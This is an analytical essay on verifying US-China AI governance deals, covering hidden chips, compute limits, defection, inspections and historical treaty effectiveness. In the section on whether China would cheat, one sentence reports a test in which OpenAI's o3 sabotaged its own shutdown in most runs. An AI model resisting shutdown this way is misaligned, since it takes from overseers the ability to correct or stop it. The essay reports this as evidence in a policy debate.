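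Several layers of verification are better than one. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of finding a secret project within a year, the project would escape all three only 12.5% of the time. Real layers are not fully independent, however, because a government able to keep chips out of the sales records would probably also choose a building that satellites would not notice. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is fairly optimistic about verifying rules on large-scale AI but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI inside mobile weapons. A treaty on data centres would not cover most of those weapons.

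### Undeclared chips

Suppose a government hides chips equal to 100,000 H100s. Each can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. The time needed to reach MIRI's limit is

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 25,000 seconds,

or about seven hours. Inspectors would have no realistic chance of finding the site before it broke the rule. In the 120 days that governments have to register their chips, the same site could complete about 400 such runs.

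Plan A presents hidden chips as a much smaller risk. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it claims that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones. Astral Codex Ten puts the share that governments could trace at 98.5%. One estimate in *Additional research for Plan A* is that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total, with 80% confidence, if it started a year before the deal and the United States enforced its side competently. A reader quotes the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a figure that does not account for the chance that somebody later finds the chips.

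Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved about 3% of the world's AI computing power into China by the end of 2025. The 1.4% figure could still be right, because the world's stock is growing quickly and China might declare the smuggled chips. But the smuggling shows that tracing nearly all chips would require much better records than the United States has kept so far.

The next table shows how long hidden chips would take to complete training runs of different sizes, again at 40% use and assuming the chips are connected well enough to work together.

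| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | about 800 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1.5 million | 28 minutes | 2 days | 6 months |

Whether these times are alarming depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger begins at some absolute amount of training compute, a hidden project only has to reach that amount, however far ahead the declared projects are. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would probably not be a disaster, since developers have released many models trained with more. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low to leave a margin below the point where they expect danger. Nobody knows where that point is, but if it were 10^28 FLOP, inspectors would have eight years to find 100,000 hidden chips and only six months to find 1.5 million.

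If the danger is instead that a secret project overtakes everyone else, the size of the declared projects matters as much as the size of the secret one. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, with roughly half of them doing AI research. A secret project with 100,000 would have a thousandth as many as the declared projects. It could break MIRI's limit and still fall further behind them.

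A pause changes this, because a secret project can catch up while the others stand still. Suppose the project has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the others have 100 million, about 67 times as many, and neither stock grows. If algorithms improved by a factor of three a year, the project could match the paused models in about four years. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects a hidden programme to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In this crude calculation, a ten-year delay requires algorithms to improve by a factor of no more than about 1.5 a year, so the plan's claim about secret projects depends on how well it slows research.

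MIRI's treaty has this problem from its first day because no declared project would be moving ahead. The treaty therefore requires finding a larger share of the hidden chips than Plan A does.

### Work spread over many sites

A project could also divide its chips among sites too small to be monitored. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so 100,000 H100s could be split into 6,250 such clusters. The draft forbids this by treating chips that work together as one cluster, even if they are in different buildings, and by banning operators from moving chips to avoid monitoring.

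That rule would be hard to enforce because each site would look legal to anyone who found it. Inspectors would have to show that thousands of sites were working on the same model. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from detecting a secret site.

Spreading chips across many sites also has drawbacks for the cheat. Connections between cities are much slower than those inside a data centre, and developers do not yet know how much efficiency they would lose at the largest scale. More sites also mean more employees who might talk. Sales records would probably provide the best evidence, since somebody has to buy the 100,000 chips even if they are kept in separate buildings, and Scher and colleagues therefore ask governments to monitor sales.

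### Better algorithms and ageing limits

A limit on computation weakens over time even if everyone obeys it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run exactly at the 10^24 limit could produce a model about as good as DeepSeek-V3 within a year of the draft's publication. After two and a half years, 16 chips could do what once took about 250, so the draft would also have to cut its allowance for unmonitored clusters to a single chip to keep the original margin.

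The average also hides sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Another discovery of that size could make the limits obsolete before inspectors knew about it.

The cost of running a finished model is falling even faster. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Part of this comes from cheaper chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the fall in the price of computation at 30% a year, so better models, better software and lower profit margins would account for the remaining factor of about nine.

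Suppose some dangerous use of AI needs 10,000 chips today. If the whole annual factor of nine came from needing fewer chips, the same use would need about 14 chips after three years, which is within MIRI's unmonitored allowance. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since some of the savings come from new, smaller models whose training a treaty could restrict. But a treaty that counts only training would miss a good deal, since Daley notes that reasoning models can gain abilities without a new training run by computing for longer when they answer.

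MIRI's remedy is to restrict research as well. The technical body would keep a list of permitted training methods, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden work. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The research restrictions would also be the hardest part of their treaty for inspectors to verify. An idea can start with a few people and a small experiment, and if AI systems do research, the number of skilled people would be a poor guide to whether restrictions are feasible.

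Plan A assumes that algorithms will spread to secret projects anyway, so it calls for most permitted progress to come from adding chips, which a secret project cannot copy. Publishing research also removes much of the reward for finding a better method. But every published improvement also helps secret projects, and increasing the declared stock of chips makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous.

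Under MIRI's draft, a lasting change to a limit needs the consent of both the United States and China. They would have to agree repeatedly to lower it, while their companies pointed out that the existing limit had caused no harm.

### Open defection

Inspectors cannot stop a government that expels them and uses its declared chips as it likes. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10^28 FLOP to train, and a government seizes a site with a million H100-equivalents. The government would need about 290 days to train the system, long enough for others to organise a response. It would need 29 days with ten times as many chips, and about three days with a hundred times as many.

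Kokotajlo expects the world's computing power to grow by a factor of ten or even a hundred during a long deal, which is why Plan A calls for destroying the new data centres if the deal fails. Tom Davidson, a critic cited in *Additional research for Plan A*, compares the extra chips to "dry tinder". One alternative under discussion would put the main limit on the number of chips, so that fewer accumulate.

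Giving each power a switch to destroy the other's data centres would restore some of the warning time, but governments may never accept it. A rival could use the switch for blackmail in an unrelated dispute, and a false alarm could lead one power to destroy equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies might also refuse to invest in a data centre that a foreign government can turn off. Building the data centres in third countries would avoid the need for a switch but give the host countries leverage over both powers.

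MIRI's draft also keeps existing chips, but it would gather them at known sites that others could disable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips may leave too little time to stop a breakout. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the weaker version because it preserves the use of existing AI and would be easier to win support for.

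Sanctions and sabotage might stop a small country, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and would lead the coalition. The main penalty for either one leaving is that the other would leave too. Iklé's complaint about arms control applies here, since a state that thought it could win the resulting race would lose little by cheating.

### Inspectors inside the companies

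Some researchers think governments could verify a slowdown without new devices. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese auditors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The auditors could read, but not change, the companies' code, messages and records of chip use. They could also question employees and visit data centres.

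The companies already collect much of this information. Choussat and Khoja say that most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments. Auditors could use AI to search the logs and then look closely at the jobs that use the most computing power. This would let them enforce rules that can't be enforced by counting chips, such as limits on how long AI agents may do research without human supervision.

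This is the strongest answer to the claim that a slowdown must wait for better technology. Anyone hiding a large forbidden project inside an inspected company would have to falsify logs, keep colleagues quiet and give an innocent explanation for the chips it used. Choussat and Khoja rely on chip makers' records, satellite images and electricity use to find secret sites elsewhere, so the problem of the missing 1% remains.

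Choussat and Khoja also have to explain why either government would allow such access. They argue that spies can already steal AI companies' secrets fairly easily, so auditors would add little to the leaks. This is less convincing, because an auditor could read everything and ask the engineers what it means, while a thief gets only what he can reach and may not understand it. They also cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's warheads, but those visits revealed far less.

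### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley thinks even a modest treaty could reveal more than its parties intend. He considers one under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, mainly to avoid surprising each other. Analysts could combine even a narrow report on chip use with satellite images and job advertisements to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. The other side can also store the reports and study them later with better AI, so a government has to consider what its rival may be able to infer in ten years' time.

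Domestic politics adds to the problem, as it did in the test-ban talks, because satisfying a treaty's opponents requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. Daley concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

The danger is real, but the argument does not show that better monitoring will usually do more harm than good. The superpowers accepted more intrusive nuclear inspections over time, and a device that reveals only whether a run exceeded the limit would help both sides. Daley himself wants to develop such devices. He suggests that experts from both countries test them together, measure what information the devices leak and agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating the devices must catch. Opponents would then find it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal came close.

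His account also casts doubt on whole-lab inspection, which solves the detection problem by exposing most of the labs' secrets. It might work after a serious scare, when both governments feared AI more than each other. Before then, a narrower system is more likely to be accepted, even if it catches fewer violations.

### Would China sign and cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject such agreements altogether. They argue that China would sign because it is behind and wants to slow the leader, and would then cheat. American courts would make American companies comply, they say, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not have to. As evidence, they cite China's conduct under trade agreements,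 German violations of the Versailles treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War.

They also think verification is close to impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. In their view, the United States should instead deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud services and expertise, and move as fast as it can. They believe the US advantage in these areas could last up to ten years with strict enforcement.

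Dodge and Hochberg's best point is that a secret breach would be easier to organise in China than in the United States, where the law lets employees sue or talk to reporters. But both MIRI and the AI Futures Project assume that each side will try to cheat, so the question is whether inspectors could find the cheating in time. Dodge and Hochberg overstate how hard that would be. Nobody can tell by looking at a data centre whether it is producing a harmful email or a legal brief, but inspectors can see whether the site exists and count its chips. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on tracking the same chips, without any help from the Chinese government.

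Denying chips to China would also do nothing about dangers that begin in an American laboratory. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it was not explicitly told to allow shutdown. If such behaviour became dangerous in stronger models, developing them faster would increase the danger.

A more difficult objection is that the United States and China may not accept the same terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts China by giving it American research and time to catch up, which Washington is likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead as containment. Inspectors could confirm that both sides were complying with either deal, but inspection would not make the terms acceptable. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States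 should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that this would also slow China, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress.

Governments could prepare the inspections without settling that dispute. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The closest precedent is the international group of scientists who tested ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Their work took two decades, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. In the first round, inspectors could try to find a small training run that the hosts had hidden in one ordinary data centre in each country.

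## Signs that separate a working regime from an ineffective one

People who design AI agreements borrow from older treaties, but for a long time nobody had checked across many fields how often treaties work. Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to check this in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Hoffman recounts for Democracy Without Borders that the project took ten years, searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

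Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

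### How far to trust that result

Hoffman's team combined studies of torture, tariffs and pollution by converting each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is. Suppose one treaty raises trade by 2%, with a standard error of half a point, and another cuts the risk of war by 30%, with a standard error of 20 points because wars are rare. The first gets a Z of 4 and the second only 1.5, below the usual threshold for statistical significance of about 2, although most people would prefer the second treaty. Researchers have far more data on trade than on wars, so part of the gap between trade and security treaties may reflect the amount of data.

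The effects are also large, at least in trade. On average, published studies estimate that World Trade Organization membership raises trade between members by about 23%, or about 50% after adjusting for differences in the studies' methods.

The evidence for the finding on enforcement is weaker than the finding's wording suggests. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* (2022) reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement provisions, as did two of the five environmental ones. None of the other 28 treaties, which included all the security treaties, had them. The evidence that enforcement helps outside trade therefore comes from two environmental treaties. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement provisions, perhaps because a country that loses market access can retaliate even if the treaty doesn't provide for it.

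States also choose which treaties to join. If 80% of a treaty's members follow some practice and only 40% of non-members do, the treaty seems to add 40 percentage points. But if 70% of the members already followed the practice before they joined, it can have added at most about ten. Scholars have debated this problem using the International Monetary Fund's rule against restricting payments abroad. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the rule tended to follow it, and Jana von Stein replied that these governments would mostly have done so anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) matched members with similar non-members and found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate.

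Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of all, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward, knowing they will face little penalty for a breach. Their records might have worsened even without the treaty.

Treaties negotiated by a handful of countries did better than those negotiated by a hundred or more, which favours starting AI negotiations with the United States and China. Researchers also found larger effects when they measured from the signing than from later legal steps. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change behaviour. Governments may just as plausibly sign when they are already changing their behaviour, as Downs and colleagues would object.

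### Scoring a regime against its absence

A different line of research scores one regime at a time. Helm and Sprinz (1999) use the formula

effectiveness = (actual result − result without the regime) ÷ (best possible result − result without the regime).

A score of 0 means the regime changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved everything it could have.

A regime's effectiveness can be scored by dividing the improvement it caused by the most it could have caused. The European agreements against acid rain are an example. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 49% from 1980 to 1993. Experts estimated that they would have fallen by 41% without the agreements, and a model of costs and damage put the best possible cut at 62%. The score is therefore (49 − 41) ÷ (62 − 41), or about 0.38 (0.39 using unrounded figures). Members had promised to cut emissions by only 30%, so the agreements would look very successful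 if judged by compliance alone, even though, by the experts' estimate, the countries as a group would have passed that target without any treaty.

The nitrogen oxides regime scored 0.31, while Down To Earth lists its protocol among the treaties that did worse than trade agreements in Hoffman's study. Both findings can be true, because a regime can help a little without producing a statistically clear effect.

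These scores depend heavily on the estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Helm and Sprinz based their sulphur estimate on interviews with officials, environmental groups and academics in ten countries, but their nitrogen estimate on a single expert. The sulphur score drops to 0.24 if emissions would have fallen by 45% without the treaty, and rises to 0.48 if they would have fallen by 37%. A different assumption about how damage grows with pollution also lowers the published scores, to 0.24 for sulphur and 0.11 for nitrogen.

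The political scientist Oran Young objected that the Oslo-Potsdam method overstates a regime's effect because it assumes too little cooperation would occur without the regime. He also called the "collective optimum" a contested idea and warned that a regime with harmful side effects could score well. In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal accept some of these criticisms but reply that the method does not have to assume purely selfish governments. Helm and Sprinz had already made the more basic point that any claim about a regime's effect needs an estimate of what would have happened without it.

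The American chip controls show how much this estimate matters for AI. China held about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. With zero as the American ideal, the controls score 0.55 if China would have held 20% without them, and 0.10 if it would have held 10%. For a treaty on frontier AI, people disagree even about the best possible result, because some want a halt and others want faster progress.

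### Organisations that meet and achieve little

A regime can also stop working while its offices stay open. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classified international economic organisations since 1950. About 52% were alive, meaning they met at least once a year and made some progress towards their stated goals. About 38% were "zombies", which kept operating more or less regularly but made few meaningful advances, and about 10% were dead, existing only in name. The Arab Maghreb Union, founded in the late 1980s to integrate North African economies, met in full in 2012 for the first time in 18 years.

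Gray's finding qualifies Hoffman's result, because economic cooperation, the most successful field in his study, also has many "zombies". These are organisations that still operate but make little progress toward their goals. Gray's explanation is that organisations tend to stay active when they can attract talented officials and let them act on their own. That is worrying for an AI inspectorate, which would have to compete with AI companies for engineers.

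*Death of international organizations* finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 have died. Losing one member seldom ends an organisation. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* covers withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and finds that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave. But in an AI agreement between two or three powers, one departure would remove a half or a third of the members.

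### Strict inspections do not keep a treaty alive

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 it invited about 60 students, young researchers and arms control professionals to spend two days analysing the data. Their analysis was quick, but it produced new counts.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight. Oversight in the others ranged from consultation through self-reporting to independent verification. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

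*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores the strictness of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The number of inspection methods and the depth of access carry the most weight. The score also reflects who inspected, whether visits were automatic, what the agreement allowed satellites to do and how much of a weapon's life the checks covered.

| Agreement | Strictness of verification |
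|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

None of the top four agreements in the table is still working, while the Antarctic Treaty, near the bottom, is still in force. Rivals demand strict inspections when they distrust each other and the stakes are high, and agreements break down under the same conditions, so this pattern doesn't show that inspections cause treaties to fail. But the table does show that a treaty needs something other than the ability to catch cheating, which is what the score measures, in order to survive.

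Miars and colleagues found that agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. Treaties between two rivals were stricter than treaties among many states. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 inspection arrangements in two-party agreements. When one state challenged another, however, international bodies carried out nine of the 13 checks. A first agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore probably rely on American and Chinese inspectors, who should count as independent as long as the government they inspect does not control them.

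### Eight signs and how to score them

The statistics and the cases suggest eight signs to look for. The table defines them narrowly, so that two people reading the same documents should usually agree on each one.

| Sign | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real change | Those with most of the restricted capability had to stop, scrap or pay for something they had not planned to | Only a minority had to | Nobody had to |
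| 2. Main actors inside | Every actor at the leading scale accepts the rule | Some do not, but those inside have more than half the capability | Those outside have half or more, or the main target never accepted the rule |
| 3. Independent measurement | People the party cannot control regularly measure the restricted thing | They can measure only part of it | The rule relies on the party's own reports |
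| 4. Detection before breakout | Others learned of every known serious breach before it brought a lead, or did harm, that nobody could reverse | They learned of some in time, or the timing is too close to call | They learned too late |
| 5. Response | The last proven serious breach ended within two years of exposure | The violator paid a penalty but carried on | It paid no penalty |
| 6. Little displacement | Activity in the nearest unlimited substitute did not grow | It grew, but replaced less than half of what the rule took away | It replaced half or more |
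| 7. Inspectors' money and access | Inspectors make nearly all the checks they want | Refusals, politics or lack of money prevent some | No independent inspectors |
| 8. Costly exit | A party that leaves automatically loses something valuable | Some cost or delay, such as a year's notice or penalties on past leavers | Neither |

If nobody has yet broken the rule, the fourth sign depends on how long detection would probably take compared with how long a violator would need. For the fifth sign, matching the violator's forbidden weapons does not count as a penalty because, as Iklé saw, it only returns the violator to where it started.

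Scorers will still disagree. When Wang and colleagues graded AI companies on the promises they made to the White House, the two scorers initially differed on about a quarter of the judgements. The first and sixth signs are the easiest to dispute because both require estimating what would have happened without the rule. Two people should score a regime separately and publish their reasons before comparing results.

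### Every case in one table

Older regimes get the score that fits most of their working life, and the AI measures are scored as they stood in December 2026. The two proposed agreements are scored only where their texts allow a judgement. A dash means the sign does not apply or cannot be scored yet.

| Case | 1 Change | 2 Actors | 3 Measured | 4 Speed | 5 Response | 6 Displacement | 7 Access | 8 Exit | Result |
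|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Ended nearly all CFC production |
| INF and New START | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Real limits for decades, then collapse |
| Chemical weapons ban | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Destroyed declared stocks, missed hidden ones |
| Naval treaties | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Held off a battleship race for about 15 years |
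| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Helped limit the bomb to nine states |
| Biological weapons ban, to 1992 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | Vast secret Soviet programme |
| Whaling quotas, to 1972 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Mass cheating; whale stocks collapsed |
| US chip export controls | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | Leaky, but probably slowed China |
| AI companies' promises | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | Partly kept; Anthropic dropped its pause |
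| New Delhi AI declaration | 0 | 2 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | No visible effect on frontier AI |
| US–China AI dialogue | 0 | 2 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | Talks continue; no limits |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 2 | – | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | 1 | Proposal |
| Plan A | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 2 | Proposal |

The biological weapons ban gets full marks for demanding real change because the Soviet Union would have had to close the largest programme to comply. The chemical weapons ban doesn't score higher on speed because of Syria's attacks and the Salisbury poisoning. The companies' promises get one point each for measurement and access because the US government tests some models before release, though a company can refuse. They get nothing for speed because a company could train a model in breach of its own limits before any outsider knew. MIRI's draft also gets nothing for speed because a large hidden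 site could break the draft's training limit in hours. Plan A earns its 2 for costly exit only if both governments actually let a rival disable their data centres.

Adding up each row would be misleading, because full membership cannot make up for having no way to detect cheating.

Measurement and speed of detection separate the successes from the failures much better than membership, which hardly separates them. Every main whaling country belonged to the whaling commission, and both superpowers joined the biological weapons ban. The two worst failures among the older treaties score 0 on both measurement and speed of detection, and no other older treaty scores 0 on either. But the scorer already knew the outcomes, and the signs come partly from the same cases, so the fit is not a test. In a proper test, people would score treaties they know little about, using only documents from before the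 outcome.

The importance of measurement also seems to contradict Hoffman's finding that oversight and transparency do not help. Much of the conflict probably comes from what "oversight" is taken to mean. In human rights treaties, it often means that a committee reads reports written by the governments it is judging. The whaling commission had that kind of oversight too, and it failed. Sampling the air or counting missiles is a stronger kind, and a statistical category that includes both will tend to hide its effect. Hoffman's result is still a warning against measurement that has no consequences, as in Syria.

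### Regimes that break the pattern

The naval treaties had no inspectors and imposed no penalty for Italy's overweight cruisers, yet they held for years. The battleship limits needed no inspectors because a violation big enough to matter would have been hard to hide. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests has lasted since 1963 for a similar reason.

The missile treaties are the opposite exception, because they collapsed even though their inspections worked and American intelligence caught the Russian violation. They score 0 for response and 0 for exit. Once the two governments no longer saw enough benefit in mutual restraint, nothing in the text deterred them from leaving.

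American chip controls are a third kind of exception to the pattern because they have had some effect on China, which never accepted them. This was possible because the United States and its allies controlled the supply. That advantage will shrink as China makes better chips, so the controls may become less effective even if enforcement improves.

Not every regime therefore needs all eight signs. A rule on something large and slow to build can work despite weak inspections, but a rule on something small, quick to build or easy to disguise needs nearly all of the signs. So far, no regime of that second kind has had them.

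### Early signs, late signs and false alarms

Four signs are visible when governments sign an agreement or soon afterwards: how its limit compares with existing plans, who has joined, what the exit clause says, and what budget and legal rights the inspectors have. Observers who checked these signs in 1972 would have seen that the biological weapons ban had no inspectors and that a permanent member of the Security Council could veto action against itself. They could have known that nobody would be well placed to detect cheating, even though they couldn't have known that the Soviet Union was about to cheat.

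Independent measurement and displacement take longer to judge. Navies were ordering more cruisers within a few years of the Washington treaty. For AI, the first things to check would be investment in whatever the limit left out, such as the computing power that models use to answer questions, and the number of new data centres in countries that had not signed.

Governments can't know how quickly they will detect cheating, or how they will respond, until someone has cheated, and by then it may be too late for the information to help. They can learn some of it earlier through drills like the search for a hidden training run described above. Officials could also rehearse what they would do if they found one, including who would pay for sanctions. A drill cannot prove that leaders would act in a real crisis, but failing one would be a strong warning.

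Several alarming events have turned out to mean little:

- A missed deadline. The United States destroyed its declared chemical weapons eleven years late, under inspection the whole time.
- Small technical cheating. An extra thousand tons in a cruiser did not change the naval balance.
- An unexplained gap in the accounts. The cause may be innocent, so a gap deserves attention mainly when it grows or when the owner blocks attempts to explain it.
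- A quiet organisation. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that stagnation need not mean failure, because regular meetings preserve legal powers and contacts that governments may need later. She recommends comparing an organisation's activity with its own past record.
- A change of purpose. West Africa's economic community did little to free trade, but from 1990 it became an important peacekeeping body.

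A simple calculation shows why one sign is seldom enough. Suppose ten of 100 regimes will fail within five years, and some warning sign appears in eight of those ten but also in 18 of the 90 that will survive. Of the 26 regimes that show the sign, only eight, or 31%, will fail. If a second, unrelated sign is equally reliable, about ten regimes will show both, and six of those will fail. (The numbers are invented, and real signs often have a common cause, which makes the second one less informative.)

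False reassurance has done more damage than false alarms. For example, no government formally accused the Soviet whaling fleet of its violations. A perfect compliance record is reassuring only if someone could have found a breach. The lack of reported violations of the New Delhi declaration is also uninformative, because the declaration contains hardly anything to violate.

### What the rules limited, who gained and how quickly

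The cases differ first in what the rule limited. A battleship or missile beyond the limit is itself evidence of a violation, while research on germs may have a lawful purpose. AI falls between them, because inspectors can count chips but may not be able to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. A limit on chips will therefore be easier to judge by these signs than a limit on research.

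The Chinese and Soviet cases also differ in who gained from cheating. Private foam makers gained in China, while the government itself gained in the Soviet Union. Breaching an AI treaty could bring profits to a company and power to its government. The national regulator would then have little reason to act, so the third and seventh signs should carry more weight for AI than for ozone. Inspectors from a rival state would also be more useful than domestic ones.

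Speed is the largest difference between AI and these earlier cases. Cheating in whaling did lasting harm to the whales but gave no fleet a lasting lead over other countries. Japan needed four years to complete the battleship Yamato. In 2015 Iran agreed to limits that kept it about a year away from enough material for one bomb. With AI, cheating could produce a lasting lead in anything from days to years. If it takes years, governments can watch for displacement and learn from the first breach, as the ozone treaty's members did. If it takes weeks, they may have no chance to learn from the first breach, and will have to judge the regime by its exit terms, inspectors and drills before anyone breaks the rule.
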